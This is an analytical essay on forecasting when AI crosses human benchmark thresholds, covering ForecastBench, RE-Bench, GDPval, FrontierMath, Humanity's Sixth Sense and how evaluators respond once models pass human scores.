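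Metaculus's professionals still have an edge as individuals. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot, and in summer four did. But a tie with them doesn't prove a tie with the superforecasters in the ForecastBench comparison, who are a different group. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment insists on the distinction because superforecasters have to qualify separately and work in teams.

Opinion among forecasters has nevertheless shifted. Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In August 2026, he judged in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) that they were close, and reported that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in an open Metaculus tournament. In November, Alexander went further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), writing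 that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional forecasting questions. In Alexander's view, we have yet to learn how well AI handles less usual questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

### The new superforecaster round

The institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. If people and AI answer the same questions, as they did in 2024, the round could detect a gap as large as the one found then, which the current comparison might miss. Good Judgment expects little from the new round if the design stays the same. It wants a continuing contest in which forecasters can update their predictions and decision-makers choose the questions.

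The new round will also set a new threshold, so if the superforecasters do better than in 2024, AI could fall behind again without getting worse. Anyone making this kind of forecast should therefore specify whether AI has to match the superforecasters' 2024 score or the score they would get on the day AI catches up.

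## Checking how earlier forecasts turned out

The ForecastBench projection was hard to score because it didn't specify which human score would count when AI caught up. A forecast is easier to check if the forecaster records beforehand the threshold, the people whose scores set it, the benchmark version, the kind of AI set-up that counts, and an interval around the forecast date. Once AI crosses the threshold, readers can measure how far the forecast date was from the actual date and check whether the interval contained it.

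Pimpale and colleagues forecast that AI would reach a score of 1 on RE-Bench in December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, averaged 1.04, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). AI therefore reached the score about 13 months earlier than forecast. The date fell inside the interval, but the interval was so wide that this is little evidence of a good forecast. Google DeepMind ran only five of the seven tasks, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), so this result wouldn't settle a forecast that required all seven.

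Scoring date forecasts too soon makes them look too cautious. Suppose someone predicts that AI will reach the human score on ten benchmarks in 2027, then checks at the end of 2026. The only forecasts that can be scored are those where AI got there early, while any that will turn out too optimistic are still open. Forecasting AI's score on a fixed day avoids this, because every forecast can be checked on that day.

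Even a detailed forecast can exist in two versions that give different results when checked. *AI 2027* is an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over the work of AI research during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), from the organisation behind the scenario, compares the pace of actual progress with the predicted pace, so 1 means that progress kept up and 0.5 that it was half as fast. METR's time horizon at 80% success grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the scenario's forecasting model, but at 0.66 times the pace in the project's published graph, which contained an error.

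The overall grade also depends on how the project averages its results. Progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace when each category counted equally, and at 75% when each prediction counted equally. The second figure is higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which mostly kept pace.

### Finnveden's curves and the models that followed

Finnveden fitted his 2020 curves to eight versions of GPT-3. *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (Finnveden, 2022) added Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. That comes to about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or eight times GPT-3's compute. In 2023 he added PaLM-2 and GPT-4.

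| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Above the curve | On the curve | Below the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | SuperGLUE | Common sense, reading | Completing texts, Winograd pronoun puzzles, question answering |
| PaLM-2 | 3.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ | Roughly as for PaLM | Roughly as for PaLM | Roughly as for PaLM |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | ARC | HellaSwag | WinoGrande, DROP |

ARC here is a set of school science questions, unrelated to the coloured-grid puzzles of the same name. HellaSwag tests common sense about everyday events, and DROP combines reading with arithmetic.

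Finnveden compared the models with the curves by eye, so the table shows whether each model was above or below the trend, but not by how much. On average, PaLM and GPT-4 were on the trend. The figures for PaLM-2's size and training data came from a press leak, and Finnveden wasn't sure how efficiently Google had used its compute. PaLM-2 was slightly above the trend at the low end of the estimated compute range and slightly below it at the high end. Those ends differ by a factor of 3.6, so its average error was equivalent to a smaller difference in compute than that, or less than 17 months of growth if training compute doubles every nine months.

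This is a good result for an extrapolation from a single family of models, but it makes the curves look more accurate than they were. Developers had improved their methods since GPT-3, so newer models should have scored above a curve based only on compute. Finnveden therefore judged that PaLM was really below the trend, and that GPT-4 was perhaps slightly below it.

Finnveden had also revised the forecast before adding the 2023 models. Research on a model called Chinchilla had shown that developers could get better results from the same compute by training smaller models on more text. He adjusted his horizontal axis to account for this, which made the curves predict faster progress. GPT-4's results are only a weak test, even of the revised curves, because OpenAI had published its scores on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks.

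The comparison also covers only the easier part of the forecast, because Finnveden had estimated that near-maximum scores would take at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, and GPT-4 used about 67 times as much. In 2023 he read the updated curves as showing that models would need about a tenfold increase in compute to reach 90% of the maximum score, and about a thousandfold increase to reach 95%. If compute doubles every nine months, going from 90% to 95% would take an extra five years. Later models do get nearly everything right on tests such as WinoGrande, but without knowing their training compute, nobody can say whether they needed more or less of it than he forecast.

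Epoch AI's 2023 projection for BIG-Bench is also hard to check. It projected that models would reach the human level of 80% at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of scaled compute, with a 90% chance that they would reach it by 5 × 10²⁶. If GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is treated as scaled compute, and compute doubles every nine months from the model's release in March 2023, the first figure corresponds to about May 2024 and the second to September 2026. Both dates have passed, but checking the projection requires a model's loss, or its size and amount of training data, and the leading developers seldom publish either. Forecasters who state a projection in compute should therefore also publish a date, so that other people can check it.

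### What 421 people predicted for 2025

In an AI Digest survey, 421 people forecast AI scores for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reviewed the results. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts. Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. This group might have been inclined to overestimate progress.

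The last column of the table converts each error into time. This conversion assumes that scores rose steadily through 2025 and that SWE-bench Verified scores kept rising at the same rate afterwards. OSWorld tests simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Error in points | Error in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low | Under a month too slow |
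| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7 too high | 9 months too fast |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 too low | 5 months too slow |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 13 too low | 3 months too slow |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1 too low | Under a month too slow |

Four of the five median forecasts were too low, two of them only slightly. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified missed by about a third as many points as the one for Cybench, but by almost twice as much time, because the best SWE-bench score rose by only nine points all year.

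Some respondents explained their forecasts. On Cybench, several relied on a sense that the test was hard instead of extending the trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because the scores might attract scrutiny. Those with low forecasts for OSWorld thought the tasks required good vision, but a model can do many of them without using the graphical interface.

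OSWorld's maintainers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and a tenth of the tasks use live data from the web. Part of the 13-point error may therefore come from changes to the test. Epoch AI first published the result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%.

Some respondents forecast a SWE-bench Verified score close to the level where they expected the test to saturate, about 90%. They argued that scores rise fast in the steep part of an S-curve, but the curve flattens before it reaches its ceiling. Epoch AI estimates that 5–10% of the problems are faulty, and the many models it has run have together solved 87% at least once. The median forecast therefore required one model to solve slightly more problems than all of those models combined. *AI 2027* was further off. It predicted that the top score on the same test would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%,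 which was less than a fifth of the predicted gain.

Respondents could also give an interval that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the 684 valid intervals contained it, ranging from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. The overall rate is close to the ideal 80%, but there were only five results, so it is much weaker evidence than forecasts of 684 separate results would be. The same people did worse on the combined revenue of three AI companies, where only 58% of the intervals contained the result.

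### The FrontierMath expectation

Epoch AI had expected models to be clearly above its 30–50% range for human performance on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. The best score was 40.7%, so the expectation was wrong. That score beat the average team, which was at the lower end of the range, but not the pooled answers of all eight teams, which were at the upper end.

The Epoch AI reviewer who made the prediction in May thought even 75% was reasonable, because about a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, and models seemed likely to solve most of both. That estimate depends on the mix of problems. The same reasoning gives 60% with the shares Epoch AI used to reweight the human results, which were 20% undergraduate and 40% graduate.

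The reviewer now blames the forecast's error on relying on the difficulty levels and reading too much into o3. The levels were a poor guide to which problems a model could solve, partly because a model can sometimes guess the answer to a hard problem from an informal argument. o3 had raised the record from 2% to about 25% within a month or so of the benchmark's launch. Survey respondents also overreacted to it. Their median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before o3 and about 10% above it afterwards.

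The o3 score also came from OpenAI's own test. Epoch AI's highest score for the model was 18.7%, and the survey used Epoch AI's measurements for the final result. Anyone who extended a trend from OpenAI's figure therefore started about five points too high.

The 2026 audit of the answer key revealed another reason the forecasts missed, which neither the reviewer nor the respondents could have known. The forecasters had been too optimistic about the test as well as the models. If the highest possible score on the original test was between 57% and 67%, no model could have scored 75%. To pass 50%, a model had to solve between 75% and 88% of the problems it could get credit for, and the best model had solved between 61% and 71% of them.

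Claude Fable 5 scored 87% in June 2026, but on the corrected test. The top of the human range on that test might also be 87%, so the score doesn't show that the prediction was only a few months early.

### RE-Bench and the AI 2027 timeline

On RE-Bench, a solver improves a piece of machine-learning code. The starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1, but a better solution can score higher, so the test has no obvious maximum.

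Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, used RE-Bench to estimate when AI companies would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task their best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One of their two methods estimates when AI will saturate RE-Bench, then adds the time needed to master what the test leaves out, such as large codebases and work without automatic feedback.

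Lifland and Jurkovic defined saturation as a score of 1.5. The RE-Bench paper had estimated a ceiling for each task, and the average ceiling was 1.67. They chose a lower number to be sure that it was attainable. They judged that the best person would average about 1.5 with eight hours per task, though nobody had measured this.

| Score | Human equivalent | AI scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | Median after two hours | 0.61 at the end of 2024 |
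| 0.66 | Median after eight hours | Passed during 2025 |
| 1 | Expert's reference solution | 1.04 or 1.13 in November 2025 |
| 1.22 | 90th percentile of human attempts | 1.27 in February 2026 |
| 1.5 | Estimated average of the best person | 0.23 above the February 2026 score |

To predict the date, they fitted a logistic curve to the record scores and assumed a maximum of about 2.0. The curve reached 1.5 sometime in 2026. They reported that raising or lowering the maximum by 0.25 would move the date by about half a year.

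A computational physicist who reviewed the model and its code in mid-2025 objected that the maximum of 2.0 was a guess. When the critic fitted the maximum to the data instead, the curve had already almost levelled off, at a score far below what people achieve. Varying the assumed maximum between 1.75 and 2.25 was no real test, because both values are well above the threshold of 1.5. With a maximum of 1.4, AI would never reach that threshold.

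Lifland agreed that the maximum was an estimate but defended using one. He argued that a fit leveling off at about 0.5 makes no sense when reference solutions score 1 and there is reason to think that much better solutions exist.

Later scores show how much the choice of maximum matters. Each logistic curve in the table passes through the 0.61 from the end of 2024 and the survey's 1.13 from the end of 2025. The maximum of 1.82 is the average of the seven task ceilings listed in the survey.

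| Assumed maximum | Curve in mid-February 2026 | Curve reaches 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.18 | Never |
| 1.67 | 1.19 | February 2027 |
| 1.82 | 1.19 | November 2026 |
| 2.0 | 1.20 | October 2026 |

The critic was right that the scores can't settle the question, because the four curves were almost identical in February 2026. Lifland had the better argument about what to do next, which is to estimate the maximum from the tasks themselves. Choosing among the maximums that have some basis in the tasks changes the date by only a few months.

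A more damaging criticism was that the simulation didn't use the curve at all. The program drew the saturation date from each forecaster's 80% interval, which ran from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and from August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. The write-up listed these intervals, but a reader could easily assume that the dates came from the fitted curve. Lifland answered that the curve had informed the intervals and that adjusting a fit by judgement is legitimate. He conceded that the text should have explained the adjustment, and that it might be better to leave RE-Bench out of the model. The project paid the critic $500 for pointing out mistakes.

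The RE-Bench saturation date had a limited effect on the final forecast. Lifland's middle estimates for the remaining steps add up to about 42 months at the 2024 pace of progress, and his 80% interval for the largest step runs from 2 to 144 months. A half-year change in the saturation date, which was the well-measured part of the timeline, is small by comparison.

By the end of 2025, Jurkovic's most likely dates had passed and the best score in the survey was 1.13. On Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher* (2025), which opened in June 2025, the median prediction of 13 forecasters was later, at March 2027.

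Google's score of 1.27 in February 2026 was above all four curves, but it is not a clean test of the forecast. Only three of Google's five tasks are among the five that Lifland and Jurkovic used. They had excluded a task on predicting the results of larger experiments because models could succeed at it by luck, and it was one of the two on which Gemini 3 Pro had improved most. Google DeepMind also gave its models 16 attempts of two hours each and, on most tasks, counted the best. The models therefore had 32 hours in total, compared with eight for the human benchmark on which the 1.5 is based. Google's figure for Gemini 3 Pro was also different, at 1.04 compared with the survey's 1.13.

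If each attempt is instead scored as a pass or a fail, the best model has almost no headroom left. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a page compiled from METR's test logs, lists a success rate of 3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates can't be converted into an average score, because a solution that barely passes counts as much as one that beats the best person.

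### Curve, threshold or test

The curve was the main source of error on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified. Forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, where scores were in the middle of the range and rising fast, and overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified, where scores were near the top and progress slows. A logistic curve with a sensible upper limit guards against overestimates near the top, and extending the trend would have helped with the underestimate on Cybench. Finnveden's curves did well on average but were too high on some individual tests and too low on others.

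A wrong human score can't explain any of the survey's errors, because respondents predicted AI scores directly. The choice of human score matters most on RE-Bench. Models passed the median person in 2025 and 90% of human attempts by February 2026, at least on Google's version of the tasks, but were still short of the estimated best person. A forecast that AI would reach "human level" on RE-Bench by the end of 2025 could therefore be right or wrong, depending on which of these it meant. The same is true of FrontierMath, where the best model at the end of 2025 scored above the average team but below the teams' pooled score.

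Flaws in the test itself did the most harm on FrontierMath, where up to 43% of the problems may have been impossible to get right. The OSWorld and RE-Bench results are harder to interpret because OSWorld's tasks changed and Google used a different selection from RE-Bench, though nobody has measured the effect. A forecaster can reduce this kind of error by saving a copy of the test on the day of the forecast and running later models on both that copy and the current version.

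## Deciding what a crossed threshold shows

A forecast can get the crossing date right and still mislead people about what the crossing means. Writers use the crossing to support three claims of very different strength, and each needs more evidence than the human and AI scores.

| Claim | Extra evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model scores higher than these people on these items | A lead too large for chance to explain, with the same items, format, time and number of attempts on both sides |
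| The model has the ability the test was meant to measure | Success on new and reworded items and on other tests of the same ability, and a check that no shortcut gives the right answers |
| The model can do the related job | Trials on real work with ordinary instructions, counting the time people spend checking the results and the cost of mistakes |

For people, a single exam result often supports all three. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) gives the example of the bar exam. A student who does well on it will probably make a competent lawyer, because it tests knowledge and reasoning that lawyers need. The inference works partly because the student also has abilities the exam doesn't test, such as following a conversation with a client. A model with the same score may lack those abilities.

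A claim about ability can also depend on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzles that come without instructions, so the test-taker has to work out the rules by exploring. EconoTimes (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test organisers' standard software and 99.9% with a "provider adapter". The higher score is good evidence of what the model can do with that adapter, but weaker evidence that it can learn unfamiliar rules in any setting.

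### GDPval and parity with professionals

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, is closer to real jobs than most tests are. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and chose 44 occupations within them that people do mainly on computers and that pay the most in total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task requires a finished product, such as a report or a spreadsheet, and the tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

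To score a model, professionals compare its work with that of a human expert in their own occupation, without labels to show which is which. The researchers ran each model three times on each of 220 tasks and had three people grade each result, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Graders could still recognize a model by its style, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Claude often wrote in the first person.

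The headline score is the share of comparisons in which the grader rated the model's work as better than or as good as the expert's, so a model reaches parity at about 50%. This slightly favours the model, because ties count as wins. If graders prefer the model's work 38% of the time, prefer the expert's 50% of the time and call the other 12% ties, the model scores 50% even though it loses more often than it wins. Counting each tie as half a win would give it 44%.

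The best model in the paper, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. OpenAI's models had improved roughly linearly, from a win rate of 12.5% for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 39.0% for GPT-5 in August 2025. A straight line through those two scores reaches 50% in February 2026. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had already reached parity. The straight-line forecast would have been about two months late, which is a good result.

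### Why parity had little visible effect

Epoch AI pointed out in February 2026 that AI's economic effects remained small even though models had matched professionals on GDPval. It argued that benchmarks need tasks that are cheap to run repeatedly and have a clear end, while real work is messier.

GDPval's results support part of this argument. The prompts contain all the background a task requires, and the benchmark leaves out work that depends on talking to colleagues, unwritten knowledge or a company's own software. In one experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing.

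Checking also takes time. If a person reviews the model's work and redoes the task whenever the model's version loses, the expected time is

time with AI = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's working time, R is the review time, w is the model's win rate and H is the time the expert would take alone. On the 220 tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the experts, so M was about 4.5 minutes. The first row of the table is the paper's result for GPT-5, and the other rows apply the same formula to different assumptions.

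| Assumption | Expected time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate of 39% (GPT-5) | 360 minutes | 1.12 times |
| Win rate of 50% (parity) | 316 minutes | 1.28 times |
| The person redoes only the 18% of tasks where the work was unusable | 185 minutes | 2.2 times |
| The person never has to redo the work | 114 minutes | 3.6 times |

Parity on the test therefore cuts working time by only about a fifth under the paper's assumption. That assumption is harsh, because work that loses to an expert's can still be usable. Other experts reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 had lost and rated only about 29% of its results as bad or worse. Since GPT-5 didn't win 61% of its comparisons, that is about 18% of all its work, which gives the third row. But about 3% of the losing results, or nearly 2% of everything GPT-5 produced, were "catastrophic", such as a wrong diagnosis. The formula leaves out the harm from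 such mistakes.

On the opposing reading, the ability is real and adoption is slow. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, and they offer GDPval as a way to measure what AI can do before it is widely adopted. Epoch AI also wrote only about two months after GPT-5.2 came out, far too soon to expect much change in economic statistics.

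There is some evidence for a lag. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating coding and other work to AI. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Nearly everyone at OpenAI used it, while use elsewhere was lower and more uneven, even among people with access to the same tool. This is consistent with a lag, though OpenAI's staff also do an unusual amount of work that suits Codex.

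OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that business users tended to shift faster towards OpenAI's most capable models in departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) gives the correlation as 0.34 across 19 departments, so GDPval gains account for about 12% of the variation in usage growth. With so few departments, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.7, so there may be no relation. More requests also don't necessarily mean that people got more done.

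Slow adoption can't explain failures when people are actively trying to use AI. In February, Epoch AI gave models three tasks from its own staff's work. Claude Code built a working copy of an interactive economic model, but many of the copy's predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article with so many small errors, even after about 40 comments, that the author would rather have started again. ChatGPT Atlas copied an article into a newsletter site and made up the footnotes. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that six newer models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, still didn't meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee on real tasks.

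Those are one small organisation's tasks, judged by its own staff, but the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance-style projects, supports the same conclusion. The best model listed on Scale Labs, the benchmark site of the data company Scale AI, scores 21.25%, and slow adoption can't explain a low test score. Both explanations are probably partly right, so parity on GDPval is good evidence that AI matches professionals on self-contained, well-described tasks but weak evidence that it can replace them. An employer deciding whether to hand over a job to AI would learn more from a month of trials on its own work than from GDPval.

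### Uneven ability: Humanity's Sixth Sense

A model can outscore experts on one test and still fail questions that most adults find easy. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents 522 questions that require inferring something an image or video clip doesn't directly show. In one, the viewer has to work out which way the wind is blowing from a picture of a striped flag. The correct answer is towards the camera. *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), by Elorian, which built the test with Scale AI, reports that three leading models answered "from right to left across the frame" on all three attempts. The same models said that two more books wouldn't fit on a library shelf that had room for them.

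Twenty people scored 93.1%, while the best model in the paper, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. By late October, Scale Labs listed a score of 55.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the margin of error is about four points either way for both models, so they are effectively tied. GPT-6 Astra also solved 40 of 41 research-level problems on FrontierMath Tier 4, so someone who knew only that result would have guessed very wrongly about the flag.

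This unevenness is sometimes called the "jagged frontier" of AI. Because of it, forecasters can't use the date AI crosses a threshold on one test to work out when it will cross one on another, even if people find the other test much easier.

Guo and colleagues also tested other explanations for the gap. When they removed the images and videos, GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 6.6%, so models can't answer many of the questions from the wording alone. Letting models crop and zoom raised Claude Opus 5's score on 388 of the tasks from 30.8% to 51.3%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 59.3%. But it hardly reduced mistakes about depth. More thinking didn't reliably help. On questions about what had happened before the scene, GPT-6 Astra lost 14 points when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from "high" to the next level.

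The human score is high partly because reviewers had to agree unanimously on each answer, and only 522 of 3,466 proposed questions survived. Removing questions people disagree on raises the human score more than the models'. The 38-point gap therefore applies to scenes that people find clear, and it may be smaller for visual judgement in general. The annotators may also have been a narrow group. Guo and colleagues say that results about people's feelings and intentions measure agreement with the annotators, not what the people shown actually felt or intended.

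The gap may close soon. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 46.6%, 15 points more than its predecessor, GPT-6 Sol. A forecaster can extrapolate these scores, but should treat the human score of 93.1% as close to the ceiling. AI would probably reach the human score and saturate this test at about the same time.

### What "superhuman" means on a test

A human score may come from briefly trained crowd workers or from the best person alive, yet companies and journalists often call a model "superhuman" once it passes one. Epoch AI's chart for Earthborne Rangers, a test based on a card game, marks both the average and the top human score, so readers can see whether a model has beaten a typical player or everyone who took part.

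The scoring method also limits what a high score can mean. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, an answer counts as right because the reviewers agreed on it. A model that noticed something true the reviewers had all missed would lose the point. A model that scored 99% would have made fewer slips than the 20 participants or agreed more closely with the reviewers, but the test couldn't show that it saw more than people can.

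Counting solved puzzles on ARC-AGI-3 would have a similar limit. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that people with no training must be able to solve every puzzle in it. A model that solves them all only matches a person who also solves them all. The official score therefore also depends on how many moves the test-taker needs compared with people. A model could do better than people by needing fewer moves.

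Crossing a human threshold shows a little more when experts wrote the test's answers. A model can beat every individual on GPQA because no scientist has mastered all its subjects. That breadth is a useful advantage, but an expert already knew the answer to each question.

Professionals judge the results on GDPval, and people can often recognise work better than their own. Their judgement is noisy, though. Two graders agreed 71% of the time, and when experts re-examined GPT-5's losses, about 23% of the ratings favoured the model. A professional may also miss an improvement they lack the knowledge to recognise. A very high win rate would show that professionals prefer the model's work, which is good evidence of quality but doesn't measure how far the model surpasses them.

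A test can measure abilities beyond those of people if its scores don't depend on human opinion. Forecasts are scored against what happens, so a model that is more accurate than the best human forecasters will score higher. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof that no person could have found. Among AI's recent advances, Kelly and colleagues list a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Mathematicians had worked on the original hypothesis since it was proposed in 1859, so nobody could dismiss a proof as the solution to an easy problem that people had ignored.

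Even so, anyone who calls AI "superhuman" should name the task. AI can outperform every mathematician on one problem and still do worse than a typical adult at judging the wind from a flag. Kelly and colleagues built their test around elementary failures, such as miscounting the coffee mugs in a picture.

### What evaluators do once people are behind

The usual response is to write harder items. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors (2026) introduced Humanity's Last Exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, because models already scored above 90% on popular tests such as MMLU. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to the exam's 2,500 questions. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8%. Harder questions of this kind are quick to grade and make differences between models visible again.

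But a question can be hard simply because it is obscure. One question asks how many paired tendons a particular bone supports in a hummingbird. A low score on such questions shows that a model lacks rare knowledge, which most employers don't need. Harder questions also delay saturation only temporarily. Artificial Analysis has replaced the full exam with a subset called HLE-Diamond, on which Scale Labs already lists a best score of 60.6%.

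*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tried to make items that are both hard and valuable. They chose fields where they expect AI to earn the most, such as chip design and cybersecurity. The best model scores 12%. They consider it a mistake to select tasks by share of GDP, as GDPval does. Their choice suits tracking the best models, but it is less useful for forecasting effects on employment because they deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance.

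Evaluators can also use problems that nobody has solved, as in FrontierMath: Open Problems. No answer can leak into the training data, no human baseline needs measuring, and a solution is valuable in itself. But scores are hard to interpret. A model that solves none of the problems might be close to solving several or far from solving any. Whether a model solves one may depend on how many mathematicians had seriously tried it. A solved problem also can't be reused, because later models can learn the solution. And few fields have unsolved problems whose solutions are easy to check.

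Testing a new human group each season, as Metaculus does, keeps the comparison fair. If a model has passed the average professional, evaluators can raise the threshold above its score again by recruiting the best in the field, or a team with plenty of time. This quickly gets expensive, and it stops working once AI passes the strongest group anyone can assemble. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that evaluators then replace GDPval's human experts with increasingly strong models. They say the resulting measure would have no upper limit, since the opponent can always improve. It could rank new models indefinitely, but it would no longer compare them with people.

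Another option is to test people working with AI. The threshold is then how well similar people do alone, and the result is how much AI improves on that. This is closer to what employers want to know, and to what safety evaluators want to know about misuse. However, such trials need many participants, and a newer model may replace the one being studied before the results appear. The tasks can also be too easy for the model to leave people anything to add, as Mercor found when a model scored perfectly on its accounting tasks. A good trial tests one group of people alone, another group with AI, and the AI alone. Without testing the AI alone, evaluators can't tell whether the people contributed anything or made the results worse.

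### Whether tests that AI fails are running out

A test that AI fails is useful because it lets evaluators say what AI can't yet do. Many people worry that such tests are disappearing. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* concludes that AI capability is outpacing the benchmarks meant to measure it. Artificial Analysis lists 14 legacy tests and has nine in its current index, and several of the nine are harder versions of retired tests. The best model on Scale Labs scores 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a test of long software tasks, and 98% on the hard version.

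However, new tests with low scores keep appearing. The best models score 55% on Humanity's Sixth Sense, 21% on the Remote Labor Index and 12% on GDPx. Cheap tests, with short written questions and known answers, seem to be running out. Models can still improve on tests based on long projects or expert judgement, but these cost far more to run. Grading one model on GDPval's 220 public tasks takes professionals roughly 2,000 hours. OpenAI's automatic grader is much cheaper and agrees with experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as experts agree with each other (71%), though OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute for them.

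The worry is more justified for claims that AI lacks an ability. A low score shows only that a model failed with one set-up, and a different set-up raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points. An evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous ability therefore has to try several set-ups, with tools and many attempts, and repeat the test when better software appears. Once a model passes, the original test can no longer support the claim that the ability is missing, though a harder test may still show the limits of that ability.
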